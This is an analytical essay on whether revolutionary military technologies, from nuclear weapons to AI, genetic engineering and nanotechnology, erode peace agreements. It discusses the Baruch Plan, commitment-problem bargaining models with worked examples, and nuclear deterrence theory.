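# Revolutionary technologies and international peace, from nuclear weapons to AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

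## Revolutionary weapons, peace agreements and the meaning of AI-GNR

A military technology is revolutionary if it changes who can defeat or destroy whom so much that existing forces and plans lose their value. Gunpowder did this over several centuries, and nuclear weapons in a few years. States make peace with the weapons of their day in mind, so some writers on war think that each such technology weakens earlier agreements. They expect artificial intelligence (AI), genetic engineering and nanotechnology to do the same, perhaps in combination. Others think that technology matters much less than deterrence and political relations between governments. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, because people on both sides use words like "peace", "arms control" and "nanotechnology" to mean quite different things.

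### What makes a military technology revolutionary

Most weapons improve gradually. A better rifle or a faster aircraft gives its owner an advantage until rivals copy it, and the way wars are fought changes little. In *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, the physicist Altmann (2020) reserves the term "military-technological revolution" for very large changes in quality, and gives firearms and nuclear weapons as examples. He notes that since about 1990 people have also used the term "revolution in military affairs" for electronics, sensors, precision weapons and networked communication. It is debatable whether these meet the stricter definition, since precision weapons transformed conventional battle but left nuclear forces with most of their value. Altmann expects a deeper change from cyber warfare, military AI, new possibilities in genetics, and autonomous weapons, which select and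 attack targets without further human involvement.

In lecture slides from seven years earlier, *Revolutionary Technologies and International Security*, Altmann (2013) pairs each of his two revolutions with a change in the international system. He pairs firearms with colonialism and victories over societies that lacked them, and nuclear weapons with the avoidance of war between great powers, arms control and the United Nations. The slides give no argument for these pairings. Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, before the first nuclear test on 16 July, so the Charter cannot be a product of the bomb. It is better seen as an agreement that remains in force even though a revolutionary weapon appeared within three weeks of its signing.

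### The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile

The term "nuclear weapons" loosely covers several inventions that had different effects. An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. It reduced the effort needed to destroy a city. In August 1945, one aircraft with one bomb did to Hiroshima what had previously taken a raid by hundreds of bombers.

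A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to trigger the fusion of light nuclei, and it can be far more powerful than any fission weapon. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, reached about 15 million tons, a thousand times as much. With weapons of this size, a few dozen hits could ruin a large country, so a defence that stopped most of the attackers was no longer enough. A lead in numbers also meant less than in any earlier arms race.

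Long-range missiles greatly shortened the warning a government could get of an attack. By Altmann's typical figures, a subsonic bomber needs about six hours to cover 5,000 kilometres, while an intercontinental ballistic missile covers 10,000 kilometres in 33 minutes and a missile fired from a submarine 3,000 kilometres away arrives in 17 minutes. These times are upper limits on the warning, because sensors may detect the attack only after launch, and someone must decide within that time whether the warning is real.

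Missiles made surprise attack quicker but, at sea at least, they also made it less attractive. Missiles on a submarine that an enemy cannot find form a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. A state with such a force doesn't need to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. These two effects are one reason people can draw opposite lessons about technology and peace from the same nuclear history.

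### Peace agreements, arms control and unwritten restraint

A peace agreement is an agreement meant to prevent or end war between states. Some settle a particular war, as the Treaty of Versailles did in 1919. Others forbid war in general, and the main one in force is the UN Charter. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, quote its central rule, that members must "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force". The Charter allows self-defence and any force that the Security Council authorises. Carayannis and Draper partly credit the Charter for how few states now declare war, but this is weaker evidence of its effect than it may look, since governments often fight without declaring war. Unlike most of this literature, their paper is about a peace treaty proper. It proposes a new universal treaty to reduce the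 risk of war from a militarised superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Most of the rest is about arms control, meaning agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Arms control regulates the tools of war but does not resolve the question of war itself. Altmann distinguishes limits on quantity, such as a ceiling on warheads, from limits on quality, such as a ban on a type of weapon. He uses the term preventive arms control for limits on quality that apply to weapons states have not yet acquired, and his precedents include the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. The parties usually also want verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Without it, each side suspects the others of cheating and so has a motive to cheat too. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification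 system.

A call for peace can easily become a call for arms control. In July 2026, a conference of Nobel laureates and other experts at the Vatican produced a "Rome Declaration". *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the declaration calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. The signatories are concerned with peace, but the treaty they want would be arms control, because it would restrict how states run their weapons. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, which eleven scientists signed in the first years of the hydrogen bomb, went further and asked whether humankind would renounce war or put an end to itself. In the decades that followed, governments mostly negotiated arms control.

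Arms control treaties and peace agreements can also fail separately. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, in 2002, and no war with Russia followed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, in breach of the UN Charter, the New START treaty on Russian and American nuclear weapons was still in force. So a new weapon that helped to undo an arms control treaty did not necessarily undo a peace. Most of the historical evidence in this debate concerns arms control treaties, so it bears on peace agreements only indirectly.

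States also exercise restraint that no written agreement requires of them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. A 2017 treaty prohibits the use of nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The closest the powers have come to such a commitment is a declaration like the one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made at Geneva in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Altmann takes it as a sign that both governments had partly accepted that neither could be safe alone. Fear of retaliation surely explains some of the non-use, and moral revulsion may explain some more, but how much each contributed is disputed. Unwritten restraint may be more durable than a treaty because it has no clauses for a new technology to make obsolete. But no inspectors monitor it, and nobody can say with confidence when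 it has begun to weaken.

### Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI

Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. It began in the 1970s, and biologists have since learned to read DNA, edit it and build it from chemicals. In 2002 researchers synthesised the polio virus genome and produced working virus from it. CRISPR/Cas9, a method in use since 2012, made editing much easier. These techniques are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The methods that may cure a genetic disease could also help somebody make a biological weapon, which the 1972 convention forbids. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews earlier international security agreements on such technologies for lessons that might apply to AI.

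Nanotechnology is work with structures between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Altmann points out that the field's many branches, which include electronics, materials and biological systems, have only size in common, so a rule that suits one branch may make no sense for another. Much nanotechnology already exists. A 2007 experiment described in his slides used nanoparticles to carry DNA for a toxin into prostate tumours in mice, where it killed many tumour cells and did little damage to surrounding tissue. He adds that the same ways of steering an agent to a chosen organ or cell could serve hostile purposes.

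The word "nano" has also become a selling point. In 2011, the company AeroVironment showed the "Nano Hummingbird", a flying robot it had built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Its wingspan was 16 centimetres, more than a million times the upper limit of the nanoscale.

Molecular manufacturing is a proposal for machines that would build products, which might include copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. Nobody has built such a system. The Foresight Institute promotes the idea, but its *Policy and Prospects* calls molecular manufacturing a prospect and rests the case on "exploratory engineering", the study of what physical law would seem to permit. Such study may show that a device is possible, but it gives little help in predicting when anyone could make it, or whether anyone will. Much of the alarm about nanotechnology and war concerns molecular manufacturing. The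 nanotechnology now in laboratories and factories is weak evidence for it, because a better coating or a smaller sensor is not obviously a step towards a self-copying machine.

AI refers to computer systems that do things which would otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising images, translating, planning or writing software. Most current systems depend on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to a large body of examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Armed forces can use AI to interpret sensor data, advise commanders, control autonomous weapons or speed up research on other weapons. It isn't a weapon in the way that a bomb is, so its military effect depends heavily on what they connect it to.

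Expectations about these fields have changed in different ways. In 2013 Altmann listed both self-replicating nano-robots and "strong artificial intelligence" under the heading "Utopian Scenarios". He considered them too speculative at the time, but thought they would bring unprecedented dangers if they proved feasible. By 2020 he was describing AI as a field of major state investment and citing a forecast that it might prove as transformative as nuclear weapons. His short passage on nanotechnology in the same paper covers small weapons, robots and new chemical or biological agents, but not self-replicating machines.

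### Where the labels come from

People began grouping these technologies around 2000. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used the abbreviation GNR for "genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics" in his *Wired* magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that the three differ from earlier weapons technologies because their products may be able to copy themselves. He traced his worry to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book about a future in which people merge with machines.

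Kurzweil uses the same grouping but is far more hopeful. In *Reinventing humanity* he writes that "three overlapping revolutions" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will mark the first half of the 21st century. By robotics he mainly means AI, and Joy was also thinking of intelligent robots, so the label GNR included AI from the start.

Other writers group these technologies differently. Mulhall's *Our Molecular Future* (2002) lists AI as a separate item alongside nanotechnology, robotics and genetics. A blog summary, *Douglas Mulhall's Our Molecular Future* (2025), gives his abbreviation as GRAIN. Academic authors tend to prefer the term "converging technologies". Ienca applies it to AI, gene editing, nanotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics, on the grounds that once separate fields are becoming more closely integrated.

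AI-GNR is shorthand for AI combined with the GNR technologies (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics). It is not an established term, and strictly speaking it counts AI twice, since the robotics in GNR already includes AI. The term is useful because it puts AI first, and most of the present concern is about AI. Robotics matters to the argument about peace mostly through autonomous weapons, which fall under AI, so the three fields to examine are AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

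### The views, and the questions that divide them

The erosion argument is that each revolutionary technology weakens the peace agreements states made before it. The argument relies heavily on what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break. If a new technology is about to make one state much stronger, that state's promises are already less credible, and a rival may consider preventive war, which means fighting now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later.

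Those who emphasize deterrence and politics reply that peace holds when an attacker expects devastating retaliation, or when governments have little to fight about. In their view, a new weapon threatens peace only if it changes one of those conditions. They can point out that the great powers have not fought a full-scale war with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons.

The claim about AI-GNR is that AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together endanger peace more than each would alone. This goes further than the argument that new weapons erode peace agreements, and someone could accept that argument and still doubt the first.

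Altmann does not fit neatly into one camp. He expects unrestricted military use of the new technologies to make the world less safe, which sounds like the erosion argument. But he also holds that bans and limits could in principle prevent or contain the damage. He argues that states have failed to agree on them because they, and above all the United States, pursue superiority.

Four questions separate these positions:

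1. What did new weapons do to past agreements? The erosion argument gains if agreements gave way because a new weapon had arrived. It loses if they gave way when relations soured and the weapons had hardly changed.
2. What can AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology do to the military balance now? A technology can overturn forces and plans only through what it actually does, or through what governments believe it is about to do.
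3. Could states check new agreements, and conclude them in time? The loss of an old agreement matters much less if a workable replacement follows quickly.
4. Do the three technologies belong in one assessment? They differ in maturity, in who can use them and in how visible their military use is, so a single verdict on all of them may hide more than it explains.

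## The view that each new technology wears down peace agreements

The erosion argument rests mostly on one precedent. In 1945 governments had a revolutionary weapon, a new peace agreement in the UN Charter, and good reason to want the weapon under control and the agreement obeyed. People who hold the argument look at what happened next and expect other technologies to take a similar course. In outline, they reason like this:

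1. A new weapon appears that could decide a war, and people call for common control of it before rivals build their own.
2. Distrust defeats the call, because each government fears that the others would cheat and that a single successful cheat could be fatal.
3. A race follows, in which each side arms partly because the other is arming.
4. The rivals may eventually agree on limits, but they write them around the weapons of the day, and newer technology overtakes them.
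5. Promises to keep the peace lose force along the way. A state that expects to become much stronger has less reason to keep them, and its rivals have less reason to believe them.

Only the last step reaches peace agreements proper, and it gets more support from theory than from history.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the Vatican text also known as the Rome Declaration, begins by arguing that the world had a chance to avoid "a permanent dynamic of fear" when nuclear weapons were first being developed, and failed to take it. The laureates mean this as a warning about AI. The physicist Mark Gubrud drew a similar warning about nanotechnology in 1997.

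### The plans of 1946

For about a year from mid-1945, a group that included the physicist Niels Bohr, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the diplomat Dean Acheson pressed the United States to put atomic energy under an international agency. President Truman asked the State Department for a plan. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report of early 1946, named after Acheson and the New Deal administrator David Lilienthal, proposed international inspection, central regulation of atomic energy, and a gradual transfer of American materials, plants and know-how to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission.

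Neither side liked the scheme's terms. Craig points out in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that the Soviet Union would have had to admit mostly Western inspectors and stop its own atomic work while the United States still had its bombs. It would also have had to trust a Western-dominated agency to take over those bombs eventually. In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets, and officials in Washington feared giving up the bomb and then learning that Moscow had secretly built one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not enough.

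Truman then turned to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who made the terms stricter. Under the Baruch Plan, which he took to the UN in June 1946, the United States would hand over nothing until a full system of inspection was working. The Security Council would punish any state caught with an atomic project, and no permanent member could veto the punishment. Stalin knew that Washington was aware of the Soviet project, so accepting the plan would have invited punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones first, and discussing inspection later. The Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote at the end of the year, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

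Craig thinks the nature of the weapon explains the failure. A state that hid a few atomic bombs from disarmed rivals could dictate terms to them, whereas hiding one tank in a hundred would gain it almost nothing. Neither government would therefore disarm unless it was certain the other had no hidden bombs. This is probably the most persuasive part of the erosion argument, because it explains why a revolutionary weapon should be harder to control than an ordinary one. But the two governments were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran in 1946, and we cannot determine from this one episode how much of the distrust came from the bomb.

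The plan was also just a proposal, so its failure prevented a new arms control agreement but did not break an existing peace agreement. Its closest connection with the UN Charter is the veto, which the great powers had made a condition of joining. Less than a year after the Charter came into force, the United States asked for an exception to the veto because of the bomb. The weapon therefore strained the peace agreement, though the Charter survived with the veto intact.

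People disagree about whether an opportunity was lost in 1946. Carayannis, Draper and Bhaneja, writing in the journal *Peace and Conflict Studies*, trace the Cold War to the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, and hope for a "new Baruch Plan" in this century. Craig puts the chance that Stalin would have accepted the plan at zero, and finds it hard to imagine an American president going ahead with the milder version. If he is right, the laureates who describe a lost opportunity are too hopeful about 1946, and anyone who wants a better outcome with AI would have to explain what, besides more goodwill, would be different this time.

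### Promises that may not survive a war

In 1955, when both superpowers were testing hydrogen bombs, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that banning the bombs would not be enough. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted the Manifesto, and Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death. It argued that governments might promise in peacetime not to use hydrogen bombs, but would not feel bound by the promise once a war had started. Both sides would begin making the bombs at once, because if only one side did, that side would win. The Manifesto still favoured an agreement to give up nuclear weapons, since this might reduce tension and the fear of a surprise attack, but it held that only an end to war itself would remove the danger.

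*Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament* (Miles, 2018) makes much the same argument about a future world without nuclear weapons. States would still know how to build them, so in a major war each side would have a strong incentive to rearm first and then use the weapons to stop the other from catching up. Miles therefore thinks that nuclear disarmament could raise the risk of nuclear war more than any other single act, unless governments can first rule out war. An agreement like the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war eleven years before the Second World War, would not give them enough confidence. He notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 links nuclear disarmament to a treaty on general disarmament.

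The two texts share a premise but recommend different things. Russell and Einstein wanted governments to renounce war urgently. Miles wants them to settle their major disputes before making further deep arms cuts, and he admits that the world will probably never reach general disarmament.

The premise is more convincing when a war puts more at stake. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, so restraint can last through a war when defeat is bearable. Russell and Einstein were thinking of a war for survival, where their claim is much more plausible. Even then, a handful of bombs built in a hurry would do far less damage than thousands ready to launch. So even if disarmament makes nuclear war more likely, as Miles argues, he could be wrong that it makes the world more dangerous.

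### Why a rising state cannot bind itself

The Manifesto describes what governments would do once a war had begun. Political scientists have used a related idea to explain why wars begin. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should nearly always be some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute that leaves both sides better off than fighting. The two sides might still fail to agree because each has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff, or because the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. A third reason, the commitment problem, matters most for new weapons. Robert Powell developed the theory further for cases in which power shifts over time.

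In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 today and something worth 1 tomorrow. B is about to acquire a new weapon, so A would win a war today with probability p1 and a war tomorrow with the lower probability p2. A war today decides the division in both periods and lowers each side's payoff by c per period.

If A fights today, it can expect 2(p1 - c). To keep the peace, B can offer A at most the whole of today's prize, which is 1. Tomorrow B will be the stronger state, and it will offer A only what A could get by fighting then, which is p2 - c. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 + p2 - c, and A fights if

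2(p1 - c) > 1 + p2 - c, which simplifies to 2p1 - p2 > 1 + c.

With p1 = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the outcome depends on how far A's chances will fall:

| A's chance of winning tomorrow (p2) | Value to A of war today | Best peaceful offer to A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | War |

The war at p2 = 0.2 leaves A with 1.2 and B with 0.4. Both would do better if B gave A everything today and 0.3 tomorrow, which would leave A with 1.3 and B with 0.7. B might sincerely promise this, but by tomorrow A could get only 0.1 from a war, so B would have no reason to hand over 0.3, and A can work this out in advance. The war happens even though both sides are rational and well informed, and even if A expects no attack. As Fearon put it, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

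A treaty of friendship between A and B, signed the year before, would change none of these numbers unless breaking it carried a penalty. This is the theoretical core of the erosion argument, but it also shows the argument's limits, because a moderate shift in power leaves the peace intact. The result also depends on B dictating terms tomorrow. If A could hold out for the most that B would concede to avoid a war, A would get p2 + c, or 0.3, and peace would survive even at p2 = 0.2.

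### When nobody knows whether the weapon will arrive

Unlike the two sides in the example, governments facing a new technology rarely know exactly when power will shift and by how much. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a weapon that arrives by chance. Two states bargain over many rounds, and after each peaceful round either may acquire the weapon with some probability. The balance of power changes if only one of them gets it. Once one state has the weapon, the other's chances of acquiring it rise or stay the same, because the other state now knows that the weapon is feasible and can try to steal the design.

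In this model a state acts on its expectations, which may be wrong. It may start a war over a weapon that never arrives, or do nothing while a rival acquires one that transforms the balance of power. War becomes more likely when the shift in power looks large, probable and lasting. To extend the two-period example, suppose B has probability q of getting a weapon that would cut A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2. A then fights only if q is above 0.8. If the weapon's effect would last for four later periods instead of one, A fights if q is above 0.2. A state may therefore choose war to prevent a lasting advantage that its rival is unlikely to gain.

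Bas and Coe also find that war can break out before either side has the weapon, if one side is much likelier to get it or if both expect its arrival to lead to war anyway. In their model, fear of a future war can be a rational reason to fight now. Earlier models did not produce this result because power in them always shifted in favour of the same state.

Bas and Coe apply the model to three cases. In June 1946, the month Baruch presented his plan, Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". He never acted on it, and the Soviet Union had the bomb three years later. They suggest that the United States held back partly because its leaders expected the Soviets to need much longer. Other historians emphasise that the country was unprepared for another war, or that its leaders had moral objections. The case is consistent with both the model and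 these other explanations.

Their other cases are the Musket Wars in New Zealand in the early 19th century and the Six-Day War of 1967. Māori tribes got muskets by trading with European ships, and those that had them attacked tribes that did not. Bas and Coe think the attackers wanted to strike before their neighbours could get muskets too, but they may simply have taken advantage of weaker neighbours while they could. The model implies that Egypt's fear of Israel's nuclear programme should have helped cause the 1967 war, though Bas and Coe acknowledge that the historical work supporting this is controversial. The cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it causes wars.

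The model also cannot show that new weapons defeat arms control, which limits its support for the erosion argument. Bas and Coe assume from the outset that the two sides cannot enforce an agreement to keep the weapon out, because neither can watch the other closely enough. They defend this assumption as realistic for their three cases, and it surely was for the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The model does show how dangerous a new weapon can be when states have no way of checking on each other.

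### Shared government of the weapon, or reliance on arms

Some people who accept most of this pessimism about agreements between states therefore want an authority stronger than the states themselves, while others want their own state to be better armed.

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney describes the case for a stronger authority. He uses "nuclear one-worldism" to mean the view that nuclear weapons changed the human situation so much that survival now requires a comparable change in world politics. States would have to give up much of their independence over security and get rid of nuclear weapons as completely as possible. This view was strongest between 1945 and about 1960, when many people expected a nuclear war soon. It returned in a new form in the 1980s, after scientists began to study what such a war could do to the biosphere.

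A common authority would deal with the commitment problem directly, because it could punish B for breaking its promise, but it is hard to decide how strong to make it. Craig thinks only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war would be strong enough, since any nuclear power that kept its arsenal could defy a weaker body. Deudney fears that such a state could become a tyranny with no outside power to resist it, and in earlier work he proposed a federal system with limited and divided powers. Craig replies that illiberal nuclear powers would see such a system as disguised American rule.

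Neither of them has a good answer to how to establish the new authority. States would have to surrender their weapons while it was still weak, or keep them until it was strong, in which case it might never become strong. Baruch and Gromyko disagreed about this same question of sequence.

The strategist Colin Gray drew the other conclusion in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that arms control is, in words that Deudney quotes, "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". States need limits most when they are dangerous to each other, but then they distrust each other too much to agree. When relations improve, they can sign treaties easily, but by then the treaties add little. On this view, a government facing a hostile rival should rely on its own forces.

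*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, applies this to a century of treaties. Dodge thinks the United States keeps making five mistakes. It believes that trade will bring peace, that negotiations improve relations by themselves, that rivals arm only because America does, that rivals think as Americans do, and that they will keep their word. In her account, the United States follows its treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. She doesn't want to give up arms control altogether, but proposes an official "Red Team" to check American negotiating positions for these errors.

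Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She cites the increase in Soviet strategic warheads after the agreements of 1972 as a case where American restraint went unrewarded. But those agreements capped missile launchers and did not limit warheads, and the United States, which had been the first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, was adding warheads too. The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 supports her argument better. It was immediately followed by another treaty that reduced offensive forces on both sides, although many people had predicted the opposite.

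Gray's paradox is too simple because it divides relations between states into friendly and hostile, and much of the Cold War was somewhere in between. The superpowers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They were hostile enough to need an agreement, but they still reached one because they were frightened. The paradox is also hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that relations must already have been good enough to make a successful treaty unnecessary.

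Another problem with counting Gray and Dodge as supporters of the erosion argument is that, although they agree that agreements fail and arms races follow, they blame hostile governments more than new weapons. That brings them close to the view that politics decides whether peace holds. Deudney also blames politics for the recent unravelling of arms control, which he attributes to states, notably the United States, that abandoned measures which had been reducing the danger. He does not think the unravelling proves that the treaties were useless.

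### A universal peace treaty as a reply

Carayannis and Draper accept much of the erosion argument but still put their hopes in a universal peace treaty. An earlier version of their paper, which Draper posted alone in 2020, credits the idea to work by Draper and Balwant Bhaneja, a retired Canadian science diplomat. Draper and Bhaneja regarded the Baruch Plan as a turning point that the world missed, and thought a breakthrough in fusion energy, which they expected between 2025 and 2035, might provide another. They had in mind a "burning plasma", a fusion reaction that largely heats itself. American researchers reported one in laser experiments in 2022 and no peace negotiations followed, although a working power station might attract more political attention.

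In the version that Carayannis and Draper published later, states would agree not to declare or wage war on each other, with particular emphasis on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war assisted by AI. They would take complaints about breaches of the treaty to the UN. An optional protocol would commit them to ending civil wars through negotiation. The treaty would take effect once 40 states had ratified it. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and superintelligent weapons.

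Carayannis and Draper concede that such a treaty would not escape the commitment problem on a purely realist view, in which states care only about power and interest, because every state would sign it and then break it. They think this view is wrong, and rely on a study by the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla of why Britain and the United States joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Mantilla found in the archives that officials weighed their countries' interests but also worried about world opinion and about looking uncivilised. If states care about such things, they have a reason not to break a peace treaty.

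In the worked example, at p2 = 0.2, war today was worth 0.1 more to A than the best peaceful offer. International disgrace would therefore prevent the attack if it lowered A's payoff by slightly more than 0.1. A similar penalty on B for breaking a promise to share tomorrow's prize would also prevent it. But if the new weapon's advantage lasted for four later periods, the gap would grow from 0.1 to 1.6. A treaty backed by shame may hold when a technology shifts power slightly or briefly, but it is likely to fail when the shift is large and permanent, as it would be with the superintelligence that Carayannis and Draper fear.

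Force might work where shame does not, but the treaty adds little to the existing means of using it. It relies on enforcement under the UN Charter, which lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto action against itself, and those members include the states most likely to build a superintelligence. Baruch, by contrast, proposed removing the veto. Draper's 2020 version acknowledges that the main body of the treaty is largely symbolic and unenforceable, and says that armed enforcement of its most important protocols would follow existing UN practice.

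Carayannis and Draper also hope that states would show peaceful intentions by joining, and so reduce the temptation to strike a rival that was close to superintelligence. That would work only if states with aggressive plans stayed out, and they would have little reason to stay out when joining demands little of them. Rivals would learn much more about each other if the treaty required intrusive inspections. Carayannis and Draper also suggest that a superintelligence might respect the treaty as evidence of what humanity values, but this is speculation that nobody can test yet.

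### Automated research and the present peace

The most recent version of the erosion argument is about the pace of research more than any particular weapon. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* concludes that if AI systems took over most scientific and technological research, and military technology advanced much faster as a result, some of the conditions that peace between the nuclear powers now depends on might disappear.

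One of those conditions is that the game continues. A state that breaks its word can expect others to punish it later, and a state that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. If one country's research advanced so far that the country could soon overpower all others, it would no longer need to fear punishment or retaliation. It would also have no obvious way to convince others that it would leave them alone. A rival that foresaw this might attack while it still could. The same could happen if new technology threatened to make second-strike forces vulnerable, even before anyone had deployed it.

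Faster research would also make bluffing and misjudgement more likely, because governments would have more secrets about what they could do and less time to understand what others were doing. A country might go to war because it wrongly believed that a rival was about to take an unbeatable lead. The essay therefore distinguishes two dangers. The first is that there is no stable peace that everyone would want to keep. The second is that such a peace exists, but leaders fail to find it in time because the situation is too new or they hold out for better terms.

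No country has yet lived through such a period, so the essay's case is theoretical. The essay concedes that, without a closer look, AI might be as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. It argues that even these odds are alarming, because the yearly risk seems fairly low now and a large cut would lower it by much less than a large increase would raise it. If the yearly risk were 0.5 percent, a figure invented for illustration, a tenfold cut would remove 0.45 percentage points and a tenfold rise would add 4.5.

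Unlike Gray, the essay leaves some hope for agreements. It recommends early commitments to share both the benefits of AI and the power it brings, on the grounds that many governments would not settle for money alone. It also suggests that AI could help with inspections and negotiations, and might one day act as a referee that both sides trust to enforce a treaty. Such a referee would supply what B's promise lacks in the worked example. But the essay says that nobody could trust AI with this role now, and that the dangers will probably arrive before the remedies. It argues that a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, if anyone could bring it about, but that a temporary pause might make matters worse, because research could continue in secret during the pause or speed up afterward.

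The argument depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would be large and lasting, and on whether rivals could foresee it. If others could copy each advance within months, there would be little to gain from a preventive war. If the lead were decisive but rivals could not foresee it, there might be no preventive war either, because a government that expected the breakthrough in ten years could find itself outmatched in two. Its peace agreements would then lose their value without a war.

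## The view that deterrence and politics keep the peace

In the example of states A and B, A attacks because it would lose much less in a war than by waiting. People who trust deterrence reply that nuclear weapons have made war so destructive that shifts in power between A and B hardly matter. In their view, neither side has to believe the other's promises, so a new technology can make those promises worthless without causing a war. Others reply that governments fight over what they want, and that a new weapon at most helps them get it. Many writers use both replies, although the two are not always consistent.

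### The theory of the nuclear revolution

In November 1945 the economist Jacob Viner suggested that if it were widely known that war might bring nuclear strikes, statesmen and their peoples could become determined to avoid war. The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, among others, later developed this idea into the theory of the nuclear revolution. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) explains the theory and reviews four recent books that attack it.

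Defeat ruined many countries before 1945, but a country could protect itself by winning. Winning no longer gives that protection when both sides have second-strike forces, because the side ahead on the battlefield can still lose its cities to its opponent's remaining weapons. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, quotes Waltz's argument that leaders who have to ask whether they would lose "one city or two? Two cities or ten?" will look for a way out of a crisis. Even a modest chance of retaliation is frightening when they could lose their capital.

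Waltz and like-minded theorists also concluded that arms races are pointless, because a state that can already destroy its rival gains nothing from more warheads. In their view, such a state need not consider preventive war against a rival that is growing richer and better armed, because no amount of growth would let the rival win. Allies and strategic territory also matter less than they used to. They expected crises to be rare, because when neither side can win by force, the more resolved side prevails, and a state usually cares more about keeping what it has than its challenger does about taking it. Waltz even thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states might do good.

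The example of A and B shows why this is a serious reply to the erosion argument. The cost of war, c, was only 0.1 there. Suppose it is higher, and that A is certain to win today. War is then worth 2(1 - c) to A, while peace is worth at least 1, because B can offer A the whole of today's prize. Once c reaches 0.5, A has no reason to fight, however weak it will be tomorrow. If B's advantage would last four later periods, c has to reach 0.8. If c is 1 or more, A has no reason to fight over an advantage of any length. The cost of a nuclear exchange would exceed the value of almost anything governments quarrel about, so c would be far above 1.

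The reasoning fails if A expects something worse than losing the prize, such as its own destruction. It also fails if new technology lets A attack without retaliation, because c then falls again and the commitment problem returns.

The theory also covers only wars between states that can destroy each other. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded it in 2022. Vladimir Putin threatened countries that interfered with consequences they had never seen, and no Western government sent its army to fight. Nuclear weapons may well have kept that war from spreading, but they also shielded a government that was breaking the UN Charter. Deterrence can therefore prevent a war between great powers without helping to uphold a general peace agreement, and can even make such an agreement safer to break.

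### How many warheads have to survive

Rendall argues that, if the theory is right, Russia and the United States would be as safe from each other with about 200 warheads each as they are with thousands. If a state has 200 warheads, an attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 10, and an attack that destroys 99 percent leaves 2. An attacker that becomes able to find and destroy 99 percent instead of 95 percent therefore cuts the number left for retaliation by four fifths.

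The attacker may care even more about the chance that no warheads survive. If each of the 200 warheads has the same chance d of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is d²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

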